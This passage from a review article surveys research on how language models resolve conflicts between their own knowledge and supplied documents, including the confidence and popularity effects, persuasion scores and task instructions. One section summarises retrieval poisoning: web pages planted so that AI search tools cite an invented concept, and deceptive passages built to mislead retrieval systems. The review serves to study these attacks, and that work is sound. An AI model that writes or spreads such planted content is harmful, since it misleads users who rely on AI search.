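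Yet matching plausibility changes what the experiment measures. Most false statements about everyday life are implausible because they violate commonsense, whereas a wrong date looks much like a right one. A test that uses only plausible commonsense falsehoods therefore won't describe the ones a user is likely to meet. With typical falsehoods of each kind, commonsense will probably seem harder to override, but perhaps only because its falsehoods are easier to spot. Both results are worth reporting. If the gap appears with typical falsehoods but disappears when plausibility and the model's confidence are matched, the kind of knowledge doesn't matter in itself, and an operator should look at how confident the model was and how believable the document is.

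## How sure the model was and how believable the document is

The probability a model gives its own answer and how far the document departs from that answer both help predict which source the model will follow. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both on the same questions. The models it tested have long been superseded, but later experiments have mostly found the same relationships.

### Altering the right answer by degrees

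Wu and colleagues collected nearly 1,300 questions on six subjects: drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and years, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the questions from real web pages, so each one came with a text that contained the answer. The researchers then altered the answer in each text by different amounts. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

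One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. The original page gave 30 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model accepted the correct maximum dose of 30 mg and a false one of 45 mg, but rejected 300 mg. Rejecting 300 mg didn't give it the right answer, because its own answer of 20 mg was also wrong. Distance from its own answer can't fully explain which doses it accepted, since it rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is, even as a ratio. Perhaps it rejected 12 mg because a maximum that low would rule out ordinary doses it had often seen in training.

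Two other examples from the paper show how hard it is to interpret a model's decision to accept or reject a document. When a page gave Whitney Jones's doubles partner as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", GPT-4o correctly answered Sandy Gumulya. But its closed-book answer had been Tatiana Poutchek, so it must have worked out the right name from the passage rather than recalled it. In the other example, the answer key gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, an average of 728 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a document with ten times that figure, about eight minutes. The test counts this as an extreme falsehood, although it is closer than the answer key to the times of real skaters, who take over twelve minutes.

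### How often right answers gave way

The main results use the same split into known and unknown questions as KRE, and what Wu and colleagues call "accuracy" is factual robustness (FR) under another name. In per cent:

| Model | Kept right answer (VR) | Adopted false value | Used true document (RR) | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 | 65.8 |
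| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 50.0 |

The abstract states that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, but this is true of only two of the six models, and Claude Opus did so half as often. Elsewhere the paper gives "context bias" rates that are half those in the table (15.7% for Claude Opus), because their denominator includes both kinds of question. Quoting these lower rates as the chance that a model abandons a correct answer would understate that chance by half.

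The rates also depend on the mix of alterations. An average over doses from a tenth to ten times the true value doesn't describe how models respond to typical errors on the web. If most of those errors are small, models will adopt them more often than the table suggests.

Wu and colleagues surrounded the altered document with four related ones and tested the effect on two models. GPT-4o adopted the false value 38% of the time instead of 58%, and still used 87% of the true documents. Claude Opus became only slightly more resistant, and its use of true documents fell from 90% to 78%. GPT-4o's FR rose by about 7 points, while Claude Opus's fell by about 6.

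### Two slopes

To measure confidence, Wu and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in the closed-book answer. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, its score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 60%. They could do this for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, whose token probabilities were available.

The more probable the model's closed-book answer (the one it gave without the document), the less often it followed the document. The slope of this relationship ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject. At −0.45, a model that is 90% sure of its answer follows the document about 32 percentage points less often than one that is 20% sure. At −0.1, the difference is only 7 points.

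The slope for distance was also negative, so the model adopted the document's value less often the further that value was from its own answer. At the same distance, Claude Opus followed false values 30% less than GPT-4o. The prompt's wording also changed the slopes. GPT-4 followed documents less, and its confidence made more difference, when the prompt told it to use reasonable judgement than when the prompt demanded strict adherence.

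*When to Trust Context* (2025) repeated the confidence result on six models, measuring confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer. All six followed altered values more when they didn't know the fact or were unsure of it. When models debated whether the context was reliable, they became more likely to accept the altered value as the debate went on. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered from memory less than 20% of the time when the error was small.

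Models from 2026 also resist the document more on well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata found that models followed the document 83.0% of the time when their closed-book answer was wrong, but only 56.6% of the time when it was right. The expectation had been that overconfidence would make wrong answers the hardest to change.

Lai and Huang found high adoption rates for events after a model's training ended, which fits the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer for 93.4% of those events and for 91.6% of the earlier events it couldn't answer questions about unaided.

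### Keeping the likelier answer

Wu and colleagues based a correction on the confidence slope. They asked each question with and without the document and kept the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's FR from 61.5% to 69.3%.

The comparison favors the document, however, because models give very high probabilities to almost any answer they can copy from one, while closed-book probabilities are spread fairly evenly. So the researchers also compared percentiles. Suppose a model gives "20 mg" a probability of 70% without a document and "45 mg" a probability of 90% with one. Comparing the probabilities directly selects 45 mg. But if 70% is higher than the probabilities of three quarters of the model's closed-book answers, and 90% is lower than those of most of its answers with documents, comparing percentiles selects 20 mg.

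With percentiles, GPT-4o's FR rose to 75.4%, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 gained about 15 points each. Wu and colleagues also tested swapping in closed-book answers at random until the model kept wrong memories as often as it did under the correction. Accuracy was then only 57.5%, so using memory more often can't alone explain the improvement.

The correction cut GPT-4o's adoption of false values from 61% to 21%, but it also raised the share of true documents against which the model kept a wrong memory from 4% to 17%. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if memory is right in at least roughly 17% to 28% of conflicts (the published rates don't allow a more exact threshold). It would have helped in the Google Search experiment, where memory was right in 47% of conflicts, but would do harm in a company whose documents are nearly always right.

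Token probability is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o gave its answers about places an average probability of 88% and got 58% of them right. It gave its answers about Olympic records an average of 50% and got 63% right. Llama-3's average probability over all subjects was 73%, and it was right 23% of the time. Pham Van and Tran replace token probability with a learned confidence for each fact the model recalls, and combine that confidence with an explicit estimate of how reliable the documents are.

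### Persuasion and susceptibility

Checking whether the answer changed misses a lot. A document might raise Kraków from 2% to 45% and still leave Warsaw as the likeliest answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use all the probabilities. The *persuasion score* of a context *c*, for a given question, is

ψ(c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · ln [ p(a | c) / p(a) ],

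where p(a | c) is the probability of answer *a* after that context, and p(a) is the average probability of *a* over all the contexts. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities at their average, and it grows as the context moves them further away.

The *susceptibility score* of a question's subject, such as Poland, is the average persuasion score over all the contexts. In information theory, this is the mutual information between context and answer, or how much less uncertain one is about the model's answer after learning which context it was given.

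Suppose two equally common contexts name Poland's capital, one as Warsaw and the other as Kraków. A model that has learned the capital well gives Warsaw a probability of 95% after the first and 85% after the second, an average of 90%. The persuasion scores are about 0.017 and 0.012, so Poland's susceptibility is 0.014. For an invented country, the model might assign 100% probability to whichever city the context names. Each context's persuasion score is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and the country's susceptibility is also 0.69, the maximum with two answers.

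Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues computed the scores for six Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on 122 kinds of question. Half the subjects were real and half were invented. In tests on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real subjects than for invented ones on 73 kinds of open question and 61 kinds of yes-no question, about half in each case. The gap generally grew with model size. Susceptibility tended to be lower when a subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was only −0.23. Rare subjects had both high and low scores, while very common ones seldom had high scores.

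Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive for yes-no questions but generally not for open ones. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the word "definitely" is associated with the answer "yes".

A high persuasion score doesn't show which answer became more likely, so *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced a targeted score. In its simplest form, this is the probability of a chosen answer with the context minus its probability without it. It runs from −1 to 1, and the document that raised Kraków from 2% to 45% would score 0.43 for that answer. Other versions give partial credit for moving closer to the target, such as shifting a film rating from 1 to 4 when the target is 5. The score also showed that contradictory statements had more influence at the start or end of a long context than in the middle, a difference that didn't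 appear in the models' top answers.

### Facts that change

If confidence protects an answer, facts that change over time should be easy to override, because the training data contains several competing answers. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found the opposite. (The result on static facts mentioned in the discussion of commonsense comes from an earlier version of this work.) They used the edit history of Wikidata to separate fixed facts from changing ones, and took disputed facts from edits that Wikipedia's contributors kept reversing. They then gave three models passages with either the original answer or a similar substitute. The models switched to the passage's answer in these shares of cases:

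| | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Changing facts | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Disputed facts | 64% | 63% | 60% |

Augenstein, whose group did the work, concludes that models are less likely to use context to update facts that change regularly. This is a problem for retrieval because those are the facts that most need updating. The gap between fixed and changing facts is substantial, at 17 to 19 points, but the effect is weaker for individual facts. In Llama-2, the correlation between the number of edits and the persuasion score was −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The number of edits was still a better predictor than popularity.

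The models rarely kept their old answers, though. Llama-2 repeated its closed-book answer against the passage in 9.4% of cases with changing facts and 6.2% with fixed ones, a 3-point difference that explains little of the 17-point gap. Most of the rest must come from cases in which the model gave a third answer. A passage about a footballer who has played for six clubs contains more wrong names to pick from than one about a person's birthplace, so part of the effect may come from difficulty reading the passage.

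Marjanović and colleagues also found no correlation (0.003) between a model's uncertainty, measured by how much the meaning varied across ten sampled answers, and how far the passage shifted its answers. This seems to contradict ClashEval, but the three models could answer only 7% to 13% of the questions about fixed and changing facts unaided, against 47% for GPT-4o in ClashEval, so there were few confident answers to compare. Their persuasion score also counts any shift, including one away from the passage's answer. The link between confidence and resistance to the passage in ClashEval is probably real, but it may not help much with obscure facts and small models.

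### How the claim is worded

The phrasing of a false claim can affect how persuasive it is. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false beliefs in 19 ways each and tested 18 open models of up to 30 billion parameters. They asked each model two yes-no questions about each fact, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They kept only facts for which the model answered both questions correctly without seeing the false claim, and counted the model as persuaded only if it got both wrong after seeing it.

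On average across the models, the forms that ranked as unusually persuasive were commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and the tone of an adult talking to a child. Hedged claims, questions and statements about what somebody's brother believes were unusually weak.

Some of this is just good comprehension. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" reports a belief without asserting that it's true, and "Suppose London is the capital of France", which also ranked high, is an instruction to accept the premise.

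Larger Llama and Gemma models were harder to persuade than smaller ones, while Qwen models were easy to persuade at every size. Most instruction-tuned models followed the false claims less than their untuned versions did, though Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 points more after tuning. This weakens the claim by Ying and colleagues that instruction tuning makes models more dependent on the prompt. The later test is better because it discards unusable replies.

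A much smaller experiment suggests that a false claim is especially likely to mislead a model when the prompt takes it for granted. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model called Minerva made 18 errors on 25 facts when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but between one and four with each of four other wordings. Du, Wastl and colleagues tested 19 wordings, and the presuppositions among them didn't rank significantly high or low, so the large effect may be specific to Minerva or to the prompts in that experiment.

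*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found, in several languages, that models object less to a false statement credited to a textbook than to one credited to a friend. This is sensible if the textbook really contains the statement, but a prompt can credit a textbook falsely. Augenstein's group, however, found that references to outside sources made little difference in real fact-checking evidence. Models made more use of text that closely resembled the question and of text from fact-checking sites, probably because those sites write in a direct and assertive way.

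### Pages planted to be found

Attackers can exploit this by writing passages designed to deceive, which can succeed where a bare false statement fails. However, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) found in *DenialRAG* that success depends strongly on the model, and that existing defences help only partly. Plausibility makes the problem worse. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), the false documents that misled models most often were also the ones the models flagged least.

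In April 2026, researchers at Fudan University tested how AI search tools handle planted web pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. They invented a "Cactus Gravity Protocol", checked that none of ten tools could say anything informative about it, and then posted articles about it on the live web. Within a week, eight of the ten tools had cited the posts. Counting from the day of each tool's first citation, Grok linked to the posts in 30 of 32 answers and ChatGPT in 7 of 20. Fewer answers repeated the invented details, with 53% of Grok's doing so, 10% of ChatGPT's and none of Perplexity's.

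The four English-language tools rarely or never cited similar posts about an invented keyboard or about the future of junior programmers. The programming question already had plenty of other pages to cite, but the keyboard didn't exist either, so a lack of competing information can't be the whole explanation. The test also didn't use pages that contradicted anything the models had learned. It shows what can happen when models have no relevant knowledge, which is where the confidence slope predicts the least resistance.

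Such pages can mislead people as well. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finishing an investigation for ProPublica and then fearing that the investigation had missed something major. A real company's fictional website and unreliable answers from a search engine had caused the fear. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company matched those of a Houston baklava caterer, a taxi service and an OB-GYN office.

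## Asked first or told first: how the conversation and the task change the result

Whether a model accepts a false sentence also depends on what came earlier in the conversation and on what the prompt asks for. Jeripity Venkata measured both effects in May 2026 on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors. Jeripity Venkata also argues, less convincingly, that earlier studies disagree because researchers had put models in three different situations without noticing.

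### One false sentence, several prompts

The 450 questions came from PopQA, which Xie and colleagues had also used. Jeripity Venkata divided them into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page: 27 to 373, 379 to 2,864, and 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, a program randomly picked a wrong answer of the right type and turned it into a flat statement, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter."

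| Condition | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | the question |
| Single sentence | the false sentence, then the question |
| Reminder | "You said", the model's closed-book answer, "Now:", the false sentence and the question |
| Two turns | the question and, as the model's own reply, its closed-book answer; then "New source disagrees.", the false sentence and the question again |
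| Document only | an order to answer only from the document, the false sentence and the question |
| Own knowledge | an order to use its own knowledge, a warning that the document may contain errors, the false sentence and the question |

The first four conditions took 8,970 calls to the models. The last two used 100 of the questions and took another 1,000. The share of replies giving the false answer in the first set of tests was, in per cent:

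| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Single sentence | Reminder | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

When given only a false sentence, Claude and GPT-5.5 almost always adopted its answer. Reminding them of their own answer made little difference, especially for GPT-5.5. When that answer appeared as their own earlier reply, they adopted the false one about 14 percentage points less often. Jeripity Venkata concludes that these models treat the reminder as another statement from the user, and that memory competes with the document only when the model has already given its own answer.

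The other three models don't fit this so well. Gemini hardly changed. Llama resisted slightly more after the reminder than in the two-turn version. DeepSeek changed most, but it kept its own answer in only about 21% of the two-turn conversations and gave neither answer in another 25.5%.

### What an earlier answer does by itself

The two-turn prompt also adds the words "New source disagrees." These words point out the conflict and attribute the false sentence to a source, and either could make the model more careful. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the change came from the earlier answer.

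Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt gave Gemma advice attributed to another model and stated that model's accuracy. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

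When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Seeing an earlier answer therefore has a large effect by itself, at least in this model. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same tendency. Plain copying doesn't explain this effect. In a side experiment on picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real first answer.

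Sticking to a visible answer looks like a bias, because the answer gives the model no information it couldn't work out again from the question. But Gemma also switched much too readily when contradicted. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than its own answer. An adviser with 50% accuracy does no better than chance, so it should never change Gemma's answer. Yet with its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched on such an adviser's advice unless its own confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

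The two biases partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 below the ideal when that answer was hidden and 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. But after Kumaran and colleagues adjusted for the boost from seeing the answer, contrary advice still lowered Gemma's confidence about twice as much as it should have.

### The popularity gradient

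In the two-turn conversations, most models adopted the false answer less often when the subject was well known. Claude adopted it for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects, 88.0% of the middle group and 71.7% of the most-viewed. From the least-viewed to the most-viewed group, the rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5, from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama, and from 64.4% to 43.4% for DeepSeek. Gemini's rate stayed between 94% and 98% in all three groups.

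A logistic regression turns this into a single slope for each model. It predicts the odds of following the document, meaning the number of times the model gives the document's answer for each time it keeps its own:

ln(odds) = α + β · ln(monthly page views + 1)

For Claude, β was −0.391, so ten times as many page views multiply the odds of following the false sentence by about 0.41. If Claude follows the false sentence 95% of the time for some subject, it would do so about 89% of the time for a subject with ten times the views and 76% of the time for one with a hundred times the views. Across the five models, β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, though Gemini's was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that counted "neither" as a separate outcome.

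Page views are used to estimate how often the subject appeared in the model's training data. They are a rough measure, since a well-known politician's father may be obscure. They also predict both whether the model learned the fact and how firmly it did. Between 38% and 60% of the closed-book answers were wrong, depending on the model, and the regression doesn't separate these from the right ones. A model may easily abandon its answer about an obscure fact because that answer was only a guess.

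The published check on this is not much help. Jeripity Venkata compared right and wrong closed-book answers in the reminder condition, but only Llama showed a clear difference. The figures of 83.0% and 56.6% quoted in the discussion of confidence are for Llama alone. The gaps for the other four models were under 5 points, but three of those models followed the false sentence more than 94% of the time in that condition, which left little room for a gap. The same comparison in the two-turn conversations would be a better test.

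Popularity was also a better predictor here than in the work of Marjanović and colleagues, who found that how often a fact changes predicted more. On the PopQA questions, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry was unrelated to its page views and predicted nothing. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to PopQA asking mostly about directors, genres and authors, which don't change, so edits to those entries are mainly routine maintenance. That seems right, but the count also covers the whole entry, so a new photograph of Rand Paul would count as much as a dispute about his father.

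The false answers varied in plausibility. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, the father of Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, who died decades before the series was made, as the director of *Breaking Bad*. These are easier to reject than a more plausible name such as David Nutter. Llama kept its answer against a single false sentence on 60 questions, some of which had absurd false answers like these. Without these 60 questions, its popularity gradient in the two-turn version was about half as strong but still significant. The follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), removed eleven items from a new sample because the false answer was implausible or the answer key was wrong.

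A program scored the replies by looking for words of at least six letters from either answer, so it could miss a reply that gave only a short surname such as "Nolan". The follow-up describes a rule for replies like "David Nutter is not the director", which the first paper doesn't mention. Scoring errors probably didn't produce the 24-point gradient in Claude, but small differences between models mean little.

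The work has a single author, who paid about $110 for the model calls, and nobody else seems to have checked the text closely. GPT-5.5 adopts false answers 71.0% of the time for well-known facts and 94.6% of the time for obscure ones, but the discussion section mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.

### Saying whose word counts

The last two conditions used the same false sentences with opposite instructions. The models gave the document's answer nearly every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they gave that answer in 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek) of cases.

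Those percentages leave out replies that gave neither answer. A second set of published rates, broken down by popularity, includes them. Together the two sets reveal how the models handled the 100 questions when told to use their own knowledge:

| Model | False answer | Own answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama | 41 | 40 | 19 |
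| DeepSeek | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Jeripity Venkata writes that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time under this instruction, but the true share is 61%. The instruction almost completely stopped the three closed models from repeating the false answer. It was less effective at getting them to give their own answer, perhaps because they often had none. Gemini had answered fewer than half of the full set of questions correctly without help. For a user, "I don't know who directed it" is much better than a wrong name, so the instruction worked well on these models and badly on Llama and DeepSeek.

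The false answer was again more common on less popular questions. Llama gave it to 19 of the 34 least popular questions and 9 of the 33 most popular. Claude gave it to four of the least popular and none of the most popular, too few to conclude much.

### The same passage in five tasks

Jeripity Venkata took the idea of testing opposite instructions from *Task Matters*, in which Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze gave models the same conflicting passages in five kinds of task. They first posted it in 2025 and published it in July 2026. One question concerns the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai. Suppose that the model has learned "fishing" and the passage describes residents working in IT, medicine, engineering and trading. The right response depends on the task:

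| Task | Instruction | Counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | copy the sentence that answers the question | the sentence about IT and the rest |
| Contextual knowledge | answer only from the passage | IT and the rest |
| Parametric knowledge | ignore the passage and answer from your own belief | fishing |
| Both | combine your knowledge with a source that may be unreliable | both answers |
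| Retrieval | answer from two passages, one for each side | both answers |

To find out what a model believed, the researchers asked it separately whether each of two answers was correct, in several wordings. They kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other. This test is stricter than asking for a single closed-book answer, and it left 177 questions for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 7,250 for GPT-5.2. The researchers then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it implausibly.

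In the parametric task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to ignore the passage. It chose its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and only 33.7% when it was plausible. In the contextual task, GPT-5.2 was told to use only the passage, and it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its own answer. Models had little trouble copying a sentence, and some did slightly better when the passage was implausible.

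When the plausible passage included an argument for its answer, Qwen2.5-14B followed the passage more in both tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% in the contextual task but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% in the parametric task, so no single score can show whether a change helps.

Stronger wording didn't reliably raise scores. Sun, Bai and Dredze tested three versions of the instruction. On the parametric task with plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B scored 18.5% with "Try to answer based on", 15.3% with a neutral version and 23.1% with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". OLMo2-7B's average over all the tasks fell from about 45% with the first two versions to 31% with the strongest.

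The plausible contradictions came from collections in which one question has two or more acceptable answers, so the passage wasn't necessarily false. The drop to 33.7% therefore shows GPT-5.2 failing to follow its instructions, but not necessarily accepting a false answer.

GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer only 5 times in 100 when told to use its own knowledge. This may be partly because it is a newer model, but the tests also differed in ways that should matter. Jeripity Venkata used one sentence with a randomly chosen answer and warned that it might contain errors. *Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze, used real passages with a credible alternative answer, and its prompt telling models to use their own knowledge had no such warning. Jeripity Venkata found that the task instruction was the most powerful variable in the study. But with the same instruction in *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 scored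 38 points lower when the passage was plausible than when it was implausible, so the effect of an instruction depends on how plausible the document is.

These conflicts also affect automatic grading, which many benchmarks rely on. Grading answers against a key is a contextual task, since the model should accept the key even when it contradicts what the model learned. In one case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and the answer in the key was only that a toothache can be treated at home. GPT-4o marked as incorrect a reply that agreed with the key, because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90.

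### Do three situations explain the disagreements?

Jeripity Venkata sorts all such experiments into three situations. In the first, the model sees one document and nothing prompts it to give its own answer, so the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model's answer and the document openly conflict, and how well the model knows the fact matters most. In the third, the task determines which source the model should use. Jeripity Venkata claims that four apparent contradictions between earlier studies disappear once we know which situation each study tested.

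A model that follows a passage 100% of the time under one instruction and 5% of the time under another has no fixed tendency to trust documents. Anyone comparing two studies should therefore compare their prompts first.

The other explanations are weaker. The best-known contradiction is between the results Longpre and colleagues got with swapped names and those Xie and colleagues got with fluent passages. Both studies fall within the first of the three situations, so the division into three can't explain why their results differ. The coherence of the text has to explain the whole difference, and Jeripity Venkata didn't vary coherence.

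The second contradiction is between models that accept a lone document and models that favour their own side when they see two. But Xie and colleagues reported both results in the same paper, and had already explained that the number of sources made the difference. (Jeripity Venkata cites another paper for one of the results, but the identifier in the reference belongs to Xie and colleagues.)

Chen and colleagues' reader rarely relied on memory when it saw many passages. At least on Natural Questions, the reader's training explains this better than the three-situation account, which attributes it to the amount of evidence. On that dataset, the reader relied on memory just as rarely when it saw only one passage.

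The first two situations are also not clearly distinct, because how well the model knows a fact seems to matter when a document stands alone as well as in open competition. Wu and colleagues found that models resisted a lone document more when they were confident. Llama followed a single false sentence 94.7% of the time for obscure subjects but 72.0% of the time for popular ones. Claude and GPT-5.5 showed no such difference, but they followed nearly every sentence, which left no room for one to appear.

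The reminder puts the model's answer and the document side by side, so it should belong to the second situation. When the closed models kept following the document, Jeripity Venkata suggested that experiments with reminders may belong to the first. If the result decides which situation an experiment belongs to, the theory can't predict the result.

### Is following the sentence a mistake?

One full prompt in the single-sentence condition is "The director of Supercock is David Nutter. Who directed Supercock?" Most people would treat this as a reading exercise and answer "David Nutter", since nothing in the prompt suggests that the first sentence is doubtful or that the person asking wants anything else. The rates of 97.6% to 99.1% are therefore weak evidence that the models were deceived.

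If the person does want the truth, the right choice depends on how often such statements are true, as Pham Van and Tran argue. Suppose 80% of the statements users put in prompts are correct, and the model independently remembers the director of an obscure film correctly 40% of the time. The statement is right and memory is wrong in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. When they disagree, the statement is six times as likely to be right, so the model should follow it. For a famous film whose director the model recalls correctly 99% of the time, only the statement is right in 0.8% of cases and only memory is right in 19.8%, so memory is about 25 times as likely to be right when they disagree.

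By this standard, a sensible model should follow a false sentence less often when the subject is more popular, even if the sentence stands alone. The strongest criticism of Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini is that they followed a lone false sentence about as often for the most popular subjects (97% to 99%) as for the least popular. Even that criticism is uncertain, because the most popular group includes subjects with fewer than 3,000 page views a month, and the models may not have known many of those facts.

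The experiment also never included a true sentence, so unlike KRE it couldn't penalise a model that ignored every document.

Errors are easier to identify when the prompt specifies whether the model should rely on its own knowledge or on what it is told. DeepSeek's 63 false answers after a warning to use its own knowledge are clearly mistakes. A middle option between a bare statement and a direct instruction is to tell the model how reliable the source is, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their invented adviser. The experimenter can then calculate from the model's own confidence whether it should have changed its answer.

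## True statements about the wrong thing, and misleading examples

In most of the experiments so far, the misleading text stated a false answer to the question. True text can also mislead, as the sentence about Kraków and the Polish kings did. Search engines often return pages like this, with last year's figures or facts about another person of the same name. Worked examples in a prompt can also mislead if they illustrate a rule that doesn't hold.

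### Two passages for one wrong answer

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compared true and false passages that support the same wrong answer. One of their questions asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997. The options are $5.15, $13.50, $4.25, $5.85 and "Insufficient information", and $4.25 is right. The question comes with three one-sentence passages:

| Passage | Date it gives | Wage it gives |
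|---|---|---|
| Correct | January 1, 1997 | $4.25 |
| True but misplaced | January 1, 1998 | $5.15 |
| False | January 1, 1997 | $5.15 |

They use the term *lure* for the wrong answer that both misleading passages support, here $5.15. In other questions, the misplaced passage is about a different place, or about something else with the same name. For example, a question about the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, comes with the population of Adams Township in Coshocton County.

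Six open models answered the 959 questions, three from the Qwen3 family and one each from Llama, Gemma and OLMo. All six are small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode and made every model reply with a single letter. The results may therefore not apply to frontier models or to models that reason before they answer.

As in KRE, the main score uses only the questions that a model answers correctly without a passage. For a given kind of misleading passage,

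lure rate = (number of known questions on which the model picks the lure) / (number of known questions).

Averaged over the six models, the lure rate was 29.3% with the misplaced passage and 75.4% with the false one. After the misplaced passage, the models also abstained on 12.2% of the known questions and picked one of the other two wrong options on 1.7%, so they lost 43% of their right answers in total. After the false passage, they lost 82%.

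The misplaced passages are true but, unlike the false ones, don't address the question. Because the passages differ in both truth and topic, Wang and colleagues don't attribute the gap of 46 percentage points to either difference. But falsehood should, if anything, make a model that has learned the answer less likely to follow a passage. The gap therefore probably comes from the difference in topic, which suggests that what a passage is about considerably affects how models respond to it.

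The average of 29.3% also depends heavily on one model. OLMo-2-13B picked the lure 72.8% of the time after a misplaced passage, almost as often as after a false one (76.7%). The other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1% and averaged 20.6%.

### How many of the answers did the models know?

Many of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. The published counts show how often the models were right without a passage in each group of questions, and the lure rates tend to rise as that share falls:

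| Questions, and how the misplaced passage differs | Right without a passage | Lure rate, misplaced | Lure rate, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, another place | 80% | 7.6% | 37.3% |
| General facts, another time | 49% | 28.0% | 82.5% |
| Minimum wage, another date | 44% | 35.9% | 98.5% |
| Minimum wage, another state | 39% | 31.0% | 99.6% |
| Facts about things that share a name | 30% | 73.6% | 94.7% |

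A model that never abstained and guessed at random among the other four options would be right 25% of the time. The models scored only slightly higher on the questions about shared names, so they can't have known many of those answers.

A misplaced passage can be a reasonable clue if a model is guessing. A state's minimum wage often stays the same from one year to the next, so the 1998 rate is some evidence about 1997. But Wang and colleagues included only pairs in which the two values differ, so this inference always fails in their test.

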